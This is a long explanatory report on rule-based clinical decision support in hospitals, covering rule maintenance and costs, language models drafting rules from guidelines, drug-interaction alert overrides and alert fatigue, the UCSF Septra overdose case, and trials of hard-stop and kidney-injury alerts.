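Hospitals can share everything outside the curly braces, but each has to fill them with a query to its own database, using its own codes for potassium and digitalis. *Arden Syntax and GELLO*, a guide by the software company noze, calls this the "curly braces problem". *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2012) lists the mapping of local data among the likely reasons why few hospitals had adopted the language after nearly two decades, along with its complex syntax and the lack of a generally available compiler. Researchers were still evaluating a new version in 2025 (*Evaluation of Arden Syntax v3.0 to Represent Population-Level Clinical Decision Support Knowledge*).

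The amiodarone fault was of this type. The clinical logic was correct throughout, and only the local code was out of date. The record system in Barcelona used no standard terminology, so staff matched local names for drugs, units, laboratory tests and routes of administration by hand. Newer standards give record data a common format, which should reduce this work, but experts still write the rules. *PathWISE* (2026), a paper on turning clinical flowcharts into software, reports that experts had to co-author 296 rules for one project.

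Testing adds more work. Most of the sites in the 2018 collection kept at least three copies of the record system, one for building rules, one for testing them and one for patient care. At several sites, staff had to rebuild each rule by hand in every copy. Some sites also prohibited tests in the live system, so nobody could confirm that a rule worked there. Wright and colleagues recommend retesting all rules after every major upgrade or rule change, which in Boston would have meant checking 201 alerts each time.

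After launch, someone has to revise the rule when guidelines, drugs or hospital policies change, and decide when to retire it. A low response rate is a crude criterion for retiring a rule. *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities*, a review, describes a system with 39 rules, only three of which led to action in more than 10% of alerts. A rule on the dosing schedule for methotrexate led to no action. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them. A hospital might reasonably keep that rule for the one occasion when it is needed, provided it seldom interrupts anyone.

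### Hours and money

Published cost figures mainly cover building rules. In *Costs Associated with Developing and Implementing a Computerized Clinical Decision Support System*, Field, Rochon and colleagues (2008) tracked the hours a team spent writing kidney-dosing alerts for long-term care. The team spent about 925 hours, worth roughly $48,700 at average American wages, on 94 alerts for 62 drugs, or about ten hours and $520 per alert. Preparing the clinical content took just over half the time.

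One person would need about 25 years to write the 5,000 interaction rules at Partners HealthCare, at ten hours per rule. That estimate is probably too high, because a rule that matches two drugs is simpler than one that adjusts a dose to kidney function, but it helps explain why hospitals buy their rules.

Costs also vary with the task. *Implementation of clinical decision support in young children with acute gastroenteritis* reports a one-off cost of €7,000 to develop and install advice for a single childhood illness in an emergency department. The trial detected no difference in cost per patient that would offset this. Donovan, Abell and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation costs of hospital-based computerised decision support systems*, note that researchers have little guidance on how to cost such projects, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. The kidney-dosing figure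 is a fair guide to the labour of writing similar rules from scratch, but it is little help in estimating the price of a purchased product. Neither that figure nor the €7,000 includes years of upkeep.

### Screening 3,125 alerts at Mayo Clinic

Large hospitals have too many alerts to investigate one by one. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for a faster way at Mayo Clinic, a multi-state American hospital system. From January to June 2023, its record system logged 51.1 million alert events in hospital care, from about 3,125 alert records. Almost 93% of these events were passive messages or never appeared on a screen. About 1,500 of the records were interruptive, and eleven of those produced nearly half of all overrides. The analysis excluded drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts.

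The team began with the record system's built-in reporting tool. They ranked interruptive alerts by how often staff took no action, plotted the counts over time and looked for points where an alert's frequency began to change at least twofold. They sorted the results by site, occupation and department. They showed the plots to a standing panel of more than thirty clinicians, analysts and managers and asked why each alert existed and why staff overrode it. When the panel did not know, the team interviewed the people who had built the alert and the people who received it.

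Eight of the eleven alerts had been firing at a steady rate. The worst alert was for home medications that nobody had verified, and staff took no action 299,523 of the 303,166 times it fired. Pharmacists and physicians share that task, and the alert fired if a physician started before the pharmacist had finished. Four of the eight alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, so they are presumably hard to remove even if staff often ignore them.

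The other three had risen sharply. One warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. The panel did not recognise the alert, and the technical group found no error in its logic or recent change to it. But Mayo Clinic had just ended universal masking for Covid-19. The alert was also originally a surveillance tool for infection-control staff, and a later change had made it interrupt bedside nurses, who felt the task was not theirs. The team recommended a silent version for infection-control staff only. So an alert can go wrong without any change to the software, and explaining why takes someone who knows the ward's routines.

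This finds nuisance alerts efficiently, but it would have missed both silent failures in Boston, because clinicians cannot override an alert that does not appear. Hospitals need to search separately for alerts that fire less often than before.

### Language models as rule writers

Language models could help draft rules faster, but the results so far depend heavily on what the model is given. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked models to write triage rules for Covid-19 patients without giving them a guideline. They ran the drafts on 3,277 assessments from 109 patients and compared the results with those from rules written by senior clinicians. When the prompt did not name the variables to use, the team could compare only a few drafts, and agreement was between 2% and 26%. When the prompt named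 the variables, the best average agreement over ten attempts was 70.7% for ordinary language models and 81.7% for models that reason before answering.

Individual drafts varied widely. With one prompting method, GPT-3.5's rule sets agreed with the clinicians' rules from 15% to 86% of the time. The drafts also often failed to label cases with missing data as uncertain. The newest models in this comparison, Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do.

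Giving the model the guideline makes the task closer to translation. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into rules. The model listed the medical terms in the text, then the relationships between them, and then wrote the rules, so a person could inspect each stage. Three clinicians compared every rule with the original wording. They judged most of the rules correct and found that the model had invented little. The usual error was an omission, such as dropping the word "urgent" from a recommended scan. Such omissions are easy to overlook because the rest of the rule reads well.

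The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 invented patients. The F1 score, which combines the share of the system's recommendations that were correct with the share of correct recommendations it made, was 82.5%. The clinicians had found the lung cancer rules less accurate than the pancreatic ones. The prompts for both used the same worked examples, all from the pancreatic guideline. Gupta and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to the more varied structure of the lung cancer recommendations.

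Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, used newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft rule code from guidelines. They corrected the drafts using automatic audits, example cases and their own review, then froze them. Small language models read each patient's record, and the finished rules determined the decision. On one benchmark, the better of two small models reached the correct conclusion in 96% of cases with the rules, compared with 84% for the best method in which the same model applied the guideline itself. On another, the two approaches were almost level, at 69.7% and 69.4%, but the rules needed two model calls per case and the other approach about 21. Larger models might follow guidelines better unaided, but these results favour using a language model to write a rule once, under review, over asking a small one to work out the same decision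 for every patient.

These experiments measure only drafting, which is part of the work. Clinicians still have to check the drafts, and the amiodarone rule in Boston would have failed even if it had been drafted perfectly. A language model could plausibly do the narrower task of matching rules to local codes as the codes change. Hospitals could test this by changing codes in a copy of the record and counting how many broken rules the model finds.

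### Repairing a broken rule

People can read rules, and that is still a clear advantage over learned models. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) point out that staff can trace every output of a rule-based system to the rule that produced it. They concede that experts must update the rules as policies change, but learned models may need retraining and fresh validation.

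Wright and colleagues fixed the amiodarone reminder the day after the demonstration by making it accept code 7099 as well as 40. The lead-test case shows that being able to read a rule also depends on good records, since it took backup tapes to establish how the rule had been written two years earlier. The same change of code could cause errors in a learned model that used amiodarone as an input, in addition to the gradual drift that affects such models as patients and practice change. Staff could correct the code there too, but they would first have to find which of perhaps hundreds of inputs had made the scores wrong.

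## Drug-interaction alerts: why most are overridden and whether that is fatigue

Physicians override most drug-interaction alerts, so even a correct, up-to-date rule may have no effect. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint covering 44 studies, reports an average override rate of 79.8%. Many researchers blame alert fatigue, but physicians also override alerts that are wrong for the patient, and they sometimes read a valid alert and underestimate the danger. Showing fewer alerts, the obvious remedy for fatigue, won't help a physician who misjudges them and may remove a warning she needed.

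### How often physicians override, and how often they are right

Override rates ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across the studies. Rates of inappropriate overrides varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Studies that observed prescribers directly instead of using computer logs also found high override rates. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts of all kinds (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

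The spread probably comes partly from differences in which interactions hospitals choose to warn about. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used rules that excluded many unimportant warnings. Over three years, clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, harm to the heart, or serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to drugs that raise serotonin.

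A newly installed commercial system had much worse results. According to AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. By that judgment, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 52 of every 100 alerts. They overrode 87% of the alerts about high-priority interactions, and reviewers considered only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. The reviewers' standard may be too strict, since a physician sometimes has good reason to give two risky drugs together and watch the patient closely.

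The reasons physicians record for overriding alerts help little in judging whether an override was justified. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", reveal little about fatigue. A physician may choose that reason because she has already ordered a potassium test for the morning, or because it is the quickest way to close the alert.

### One teaching hospital over three years

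Overrides also differ greatly between types of alert within one hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study by Nanji, Seger and colleagues, who examined three years of drug alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians there overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. They overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but this average combines very different results:

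| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Switch to a drug on the hospital's approved list | 82.5% |
| Switch because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Switch because of the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts happen because the alerts are poor. For example, a patient's record may still list a penicillin allergy although she has since taken the drug without a reaction. With kidney alerts, nearly every override was a mistake. A hospital that tracked only its overall override rate would miss this difference and might cut the kidney alerts along with the allergy ones.

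Age and laboratory checks were also among the weaker categories in Leapfrog's test of dangerous orders. If a hospital turns on the checks it lacks, its physicians may well ignore them. However, the hospital in this study used an older, home-built record system, and AHRQ PSNet cautions that the results may not apply to commercial systems.

Whether an override was appropriate is a matter of judgement. Ray and colleagues found that only three of the 22 systematic reviews they examined reported how many overrides were appropriate. In the original studies, some reviewers judged overrides using criteria from guidelines and earlier research, while others did not report how they had decided. Reviewers who work from a chart also can't see everything the physician knew at the bedside.

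### Two record systems in the same intensive care units

Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced its home-built record system with a commercial one in May 2015. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared alerts in three adult intensive care units from October to December 2011 with those in the same months of 2015. The units had about as many beds as before and physicians placed fewer drug orders, yet overrides rose from 1,030 to 5,535, or from 24 to 150 per 1,000 orders. The override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%.

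The hospital's experts had spent years adjusting the old rules in response to research and user complaints, and most of that work did not carry over to the new system. The old system had warned the physician as soon as she chose a drug, but the new one held every alert until she signed her orders, then showed them all together and let her dismiss several at once. If she wanted to change one drug, she had to enter all the orders again, which gave her a reason to override even a good alert.

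Wong and colleagues looked separately at drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat that shows on an electrocardiogram. Two such drugs together can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Both systems warned about them:

| Drug combined with another that lengthens the QT interval | Overrides, home-built system | Overrides, commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone (for irregular heartbeats) | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 138 of 141 (97.9%) |
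| Ondansetron (for nausea) | 46 of 68 (67.6%) | 357 of 385 (92.7%) |
| Haloperidol (for agitation) | 60 of 82 (73.2%) | 436 of 453 (96.2%) |

The team had expected similar override rates for these alerts in both systems, and took the difference as support for alert fatigue. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the new system produced about five times as many QT alerts from a similar number of patients, so its rules probably included milder combinations, which physicians could reasonably dismiss. The comparison shows that override rates depend heavily on the software, but it can't isolate fatigue because the rules, timing and number of alerts all changed together.

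### Telling the explanations apart

Some overrides in the same intensive care units can be explained without fatigue, because the alerts were clearly wrong for the patient. The old system warned physicians about giving ceftriaxone with intravenous calcium, a combination that is dangerous for newborns. An error in the system made the warning appear for adults, and physicians overrode it 21 times. In the new system, most of the kidney alerts that physicians dismissed concerned minerals such as potassium, although the orders were for limited doses that suited the patient's blood level.

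Misjudgement is different, because the physician takes in a valid alert and decides wrongly. She may not know how severe the interaction is, or the message may not make it clear. With fatigue, she might have followed the same alert if she had seen fewer useless ones before it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the data:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The alert was wrong for the patient | Reviewers judge most overrides appropriate, however many alerts physicians receive |
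| The physician misjudged a valid alert | Inappropriate overrides cluster in certain types of alert and stay steady as the alert burden changes |
| Too many alerts dulled the response | Inappropriate overrides of the same alerts rise with the alert burden and fall when staff remove useless alerts |

Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert, because physicians who dismissed everything by reflex would override every type at about the same rate. In an outpatient study that Ray and colleagues cite, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. They think this may point to misjudgement or poor design, in which case stating the danger more clearly could help more than cutting alerts.

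Data from Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, also suggest that clinicians do not override alerts purely by reflex. Allergy and interaction alerts there appeared in the same window, in the same font and colour. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that when an order raised only one alert, clinicians accepted 21.4% of the allergy alerts and 2.1% of the interaction alerts, so they must have read enough to tell the two apart. Physicians in an academic emergency department evidently did not dismiss all alerts alike either. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, which covers 102,887 alerts there, reports that they overrode 57.1% of those for the sickest patients and 68.6% of those for the least sick.

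But fatigue need not affect every type of alert. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition that limits fatigue to a declining response to a particular type of alert after repeated exposure. By that definition, clinicians at Bayview could have been tired of interaction alerts while still reading the others. To test for this narrower kind of fatigue, researchers have to track responses to the same alerts over time or as the alert burden changes.

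### More alerts and repeated alerts

The most detailed test of the alert burden comes from outpatient care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York over three and a half years. The data covered 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The study tested two possible explanations for alert fatigue, which were cognitive overload, where clinicians get more information than they can sort into relevant and irrelevant, and desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert each time they see it again.

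For reminders, the results partly fit overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But the number of patients a clinician saw and the number of visits made no detectable difference.

A drop of 30% per reminder is large enough to cancel out the benefit of adding one. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, close to the typical figures in the study. If the relationship is causal, her responses would change as follows:

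| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 |

A clinician would act on fewer reminders with five on the screen than with three. The relationship may not be causal, because clinicians who get more reminders tend to have more complicated patients, and a clinician treating heart failure may sensibly postpone a cholesterol test. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what overload would produce. The team suspects that an unmeasured difference between their patients was responsible.

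Another explanation for the finding on repeats is that a clinician who has already considered a warning and decided not to follow it learns nothing when it reappears, so dismissing it again may be reasonable. Repeats made up roughly a third of drug alerts for the typical clinician, and clinicians who overrode an alert the first time overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Ancker and colleagues could not review over a million alerts by hand, so they don't know how many of these overrides were appropriate.

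Drug alerts in the study were nearly useless for testing fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the acceptance rate almost no room to fall. The study's strongest figures therefore come from reminders and may not hold for interaction alerts, although the pattern for repeated drug alerts was similar.

Ancker and colleagues cite earlier studies that give mixed evidence on alert fatigue. In a review of overridden interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts on the screen at the same time. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Such comparisons between hospitals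 are weak evidence, because a hospital with few alerts may also have chosen them badly.

### Whether responses fall over time

If clinicians become desensitised to an alert, they should respond well to it when it is new and less well later. Ancker and colleagues looked for this pattern in six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came in later in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

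Other studies have found that doctors became less responsive to alerts over time. In one that Ancker and colleagues cite, physicians' response rate to alerts encouraging them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, which followed a tertiary hospital for 18 months, overrides rose more among doctors who received more alerts, and more among trainees than among senior staff.

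Physicians' responses to recruitment alerts may not show how they respond to safety warnings, because they can ignore a recruitment alert without endangering anyone. The four-point rise over nine years could come from changes to the rules or from patients' allergy lists getting longer. The 18-month study is more persuasive because it links the change over time to the number of alerts each doctor received. However, doctors who get many alerts also treat different patients and prescribe different drugs.

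### What happens when a hospital removes alerts

If useless alerts cause fatigue, removing them should improve the response to those that remain. Bayview tried this in January 2014. The hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones, and the share of drug orders that raised any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The study compared the five months before the change with the five months after it, using orders that raised a single alert:

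| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, which looks like a recovery from fatigue. But the earlier figure includes both intermediate and severe alerts, because the data did not distinguish them. Suppose that there were as many severe alerts before the change as after it, and that clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of them. That accounts for 175 of the 398 acceptances. The other 223 would then come from 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of

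223 / 14,756 = 1.5%.

Clinicians may well have accepted a smaller share of the milder alerts than of the severe ones. If so, the average would rise from 2.1% to 3.9% even if clinicians treated severe alerts the same as before. The same problem affects another result that Ancker and colleagues cite, in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital retired irrelevant alerts.

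Duplicate-drug and allergy alerts are a better test because Bayview did not change those rules. If the change had restored clinicians' attention in general, they should have accepted a larger share of both. Instead they accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a smaller share of allergy alerts. This is evidence against general fatigue, but it is not decisive. Clinicians still received alerts on about one order in six, so the reduction may have been too small to relieve fatigue. Some orders were also counted in the comparison only after the change, because they had previously raised an intermediate interaction alert too.

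AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from an American organisation of nurse leaders, reports that in a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the system warned only about high-risk interactions. The trial avoids the problem of changing averages because it counted dangerous combinations that patients received, and deleting other alerts does not in itself change that number. It is therefore stronger evidence than Bayview's that low-value alerts weaken the response to important ones, but it doesn't show why. Physicians may have been less worn out, or may have learned that any alert they still saw meant serious danger. The effect was modest, since most of the high-risk combinations still reached patients.

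A limited form of fatigue seems likely. Irrelevant and repeated alerts probably make physicians less responsive, especially when several appear together, but there is little sign that seeing more patients has the same effect. Fatigue can't fully explain high override rates, because at some hospitals reviewers judge most overrides correct.

### How junior doctors describe it

Logs record what physicians clicked but not what they were thinking. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). The doctors said they sometimes failed to notice an alert, mainly when it did not interrupt them. More often they recognised its title or layout and closed it without reading the rest, which one doctor compared to whack-a-mole. At other times an alert was so long or unclear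 that it took effort to work out what to do.

The doctors often did not find it tiring to dismiss alerts at a glance. Many thought they could recognise these alerts quickly and accurately, and some still found them useful as a brief prompt. Interpreting an unclear alert was much more tiring, and some doctors eventually began overriding such alerts quickly to spare themselves the effort. Response times are therefore hard to interpret, since a quick dismissal may come from inattention or experience, and a slow response from careful thought or confusion.

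Few of the doctors blamed the number of alerts alone. They complained about repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving at once, which broadly agrees with Ancker and colleagues' figures for reminders. They also described pressures that an alert log would not record, including pagers, phone calls, night shifts and senior colleagues who clicked through alerts in front of them. One explained an override by saying "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". The alert may be valid and the junior doctor may understand it, but the decision belongs to someone more senior, so a better alert won't help unless it also reaches that person.

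Interviews are also limited because people can't report alerts they never noticed and may overrate how well they judge the rest. Newton and colleagues recommend combining doctors' accounts with data from the record system. As far as they know, their participants had used only rule-based alerts. They suggest that alerts learned from data could be more relevant but harder to interpret, and that physicians might accept them automatically because they are usually right.

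### A proposed measure of fatigue

Ray and colleagues found only one systematic review with a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. That review suggested that future studies count inappropriate overrides per alert and separately measure mental workload or desensitisation.

Ray and colleagues propose instead to look for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A response is appropriate if the physician follows an alert that she should follow or overrides one that she should override, so

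appropriate response rate = (valid alerts followed + irrelevant alerts overridden) / all alerts reviewed.

Suppose a hospital reviews 200 interaction alerts each month, of which 40 are valid. The invented figures below compare a baseline month with one six months later. The last column shows a physician who overrides every alert.

| | Baseline | Six months later | Overriding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
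| Valid alerts followed, out of 40 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts overridden, out of 160 | 156 | 158 | 160 |
| Appropriate responses, out of 200 | 186 (93%) | 170 (85%) | 160 (80%) |
| Override rate | 83% | 93% | 100% |

The appropriate response rate has fallen by 8 percentage points. If it stays that low for several months, and the hospital can rule out other causes such as a busy winter, Ray and colleagues would treat the fall as a sign of fatigue and use its size to measure the extent of the fatigue. The fall must be sustained because a temporary one could easily have another cause. Unlike the override rate, this measure does not count against a physician who correctly dismisses a bad alert.

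The example also shows that the overall measure is not very sensitive to changes in how physicians respond to valid alerts. The share of valid alerts they follow has fallen from 75% to 30%, but the overall measure has fallen only from 93% to 85%. Because most of the alerts are irrelevant, even a physician who overrides everything scores 80%. A hospital would do better to report the response to valid alerts separately, although it would then have to review many more alerts to find enough valid ones.

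Ray and colleagues describe their proposal as hypothetical. To validate it, researchers would need to test whether such declines accompany more alerts, lower relevance, and separate measures of overload or distrust. The proposal also requires clinicians to judge a sample of alerts regularly, which few hospitals are likely to do now. A hospital that plans to add learned alerts would need to start these reviews before switching the new alerts on, to have a baseline for judging whether they have weakened clinicians' response to the old ones.

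## Patient harm: an ignored overdose warning and trials of alerts that interrupt

In 2013 a doctor and a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) each dismissed a correct overdose warning, and a 16-year-old patient then swallowed about 39 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine there, interviewed the staff involved and made the error the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*, as he explains in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). Researchers have run a randomised trial of an obvious remedy, a warning that staff cannot dismiss, and others have tested whether alerts improve patients' health. The results are less encouraging than the overdose might suggest.

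### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had a rare genetic disorder that causes repeated infections, and he had come to UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day.

The error began with a correction. Patricia Salber's review of the book, *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (2015), explains that a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her first order so that the dose would be 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160. But the hospital had set up its order entry system to keep whichever unit the prescriber had last used, and her first order had been in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Working back from the number of tablets, the boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg, so the new order came to

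160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

The resident closed an alert warning of the overdose, and the pharmacist closed one too. The order then went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which packed the tablets as ordered. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says that a technician would previously have filled such an order from a jar, and would probably have stopped halfway through to ask the pharmacist what was going on.

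The last check was a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a unit she didn't know. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose looked high and considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. Wachter adds that she was afraid of looking foolish. She knew the order had already gone through a doctor and a pharmacist, and she believed her barcode scanner would show whether the dose was right.

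The scanner only compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, so it could not show whether the order itself was wrong. After she scanned the first tablet, it showed that she needed 38 more. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. He took them all without objecting, possibly because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

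Staff discovered the overdose only when the patient complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling that left him "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the tablets, he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### How much the number of alerts mattered

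Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that doctors at UCSF received 30,000 computer alerts a month and pharmacists 160,000. The pharmacists as a group therefore received about 220 an hour, around the clock. These counts exclude alarms from bedside monitors. The pharmacist who closed the overdose warning shared a very small room with three others and was getting alerts on many other orders at the same time. Wachter considers alert fatigue perhaps the clearest danger that computers have brought to patient safety.

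In this case he is probably right about the two dismissals. The alerts were valid, and no competent physician or pharmacist would knowingly approve 38½ tablets, so probably neither of them took in what the message meant. But fatigue may not be the whole explanation. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog, recalls from the book that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed the order was part of a new research protocol, which would mean the pharmacist noticed the dose and explained it away.

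Halving the number of alerts would also have left the other steps unchanged: the system would still have kept the wrong dosing unit, the robot would still have packed the tablets, and the nurse would still have been on an unfamiliar ward with a scanner that confirmed the order. Her problem was false reassurance rather than too many warnings. In *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Healthcare Informatics, 2015), Wachter said that in such errors "it's never one thing, it's 10 things". The easiest way to stop this one was probably at the first step, by making the prescriber choose the dosing unit each time.

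Incident statistics don't show how often alert overload contributes to harm. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Wachter cites a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% of them to technology. He thinks the figure is too low, partly because an error that follows an ignored alert may be counted as the clinician's mistake, even if she had 57 other alerts that day. He still has no doubt that hospitals are safer with computers than without them.

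### A block on warfarin with an antibiotic

If the overdose alert had blocked the order, the boy would probably have received one tablet. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania had already tried such a block with the same antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (brand name Septra). The drug raises the risk of bleeding in patients taking the blood thinner warfarin.

The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice. Clinicians with the new alert who tried to combine the two drugs could not continue without phoning the pharmacy (International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*). The title of the trial report calls the alert a "nearly hard-stop" because a phone call could still get the order through (AHRQ PSNet's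 *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016)). The hospitals used a commercial order entry system. Strom told HealthExec that the team chose one deliberately because most earlier studies came from organisations that had built software to fit their own needs (*CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*).

The block made clinicians much less likely to reorder the drug. Penn Medicine reports that the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these set off an alert. The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. Clinicians in the hard-stop group still reordered the drug within ten minutes after about 43% of alerts, presumably by making the call.

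After six months the university's institutional review board, which protects research participants, stopped the trial. Four patients in the hard-stop group had not received warfarin or the antibiotic when they needed it. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four were harmed, but Strom says in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that "putting it in place actually hurt people". Most likely, the patients went without a treatment they needed for a time but suffered no lasting injury.

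The hard-stop group received only some of the 342 alerts, so its four delays mean that more than 1% of its alerts delayed a treatment that someone needed. The trial was far too small to measure how many bleeds the block prevented, so it can't show whether that benefit justified the delays. Its main measure is also flawed, because a physician giving up on a drug that her patient needed would count as a desired response.

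A hard stop is therefore a good choice only for orders that no patient could need. Prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is usually a mistake, but a few patients have an infection for which the antibiotic is worth the risk of bleeding. No patient needs 38½ tablets at once, and a block set well above the highest ordinary dose would have stopped the UCSF order with almost no chance of delaying a legitimate one. But hospitals have to set such limits correctly. The sodium bicarbonate limit in Seoul was far too low, and a hard stop at that limit would have delayed urgent treatment.

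### Kidney alerts that were accurate but did not help

Strom's trial measured orders rather than patients' health. For health outcomes, the largest body of randomised evidence concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital and raises the risk of death. The usual alert applies an international definition based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail:

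- IF creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours
- OR has reached 1.5 times its lowest value of the previous seven days
- THEN warn of acute kidney injury.

This rule restates the definition of the condition, so it is about as accurate as a rule can be. If accuracy were enough to make alerts work, these should work.

F. Perry Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania and published it in 2015. They assigned 1,201 patients with kidney injury to the alert and 1,192 to usual care. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes how the system paged the patient's clinician and pharmacist within an hour, with a link to treatment guidelines. A week later, the groups did not differ in the main outcome, which combined the rise in creatinine, dialysis and death. The odds of death were 1.16 times as high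 with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.81 to 1.68.

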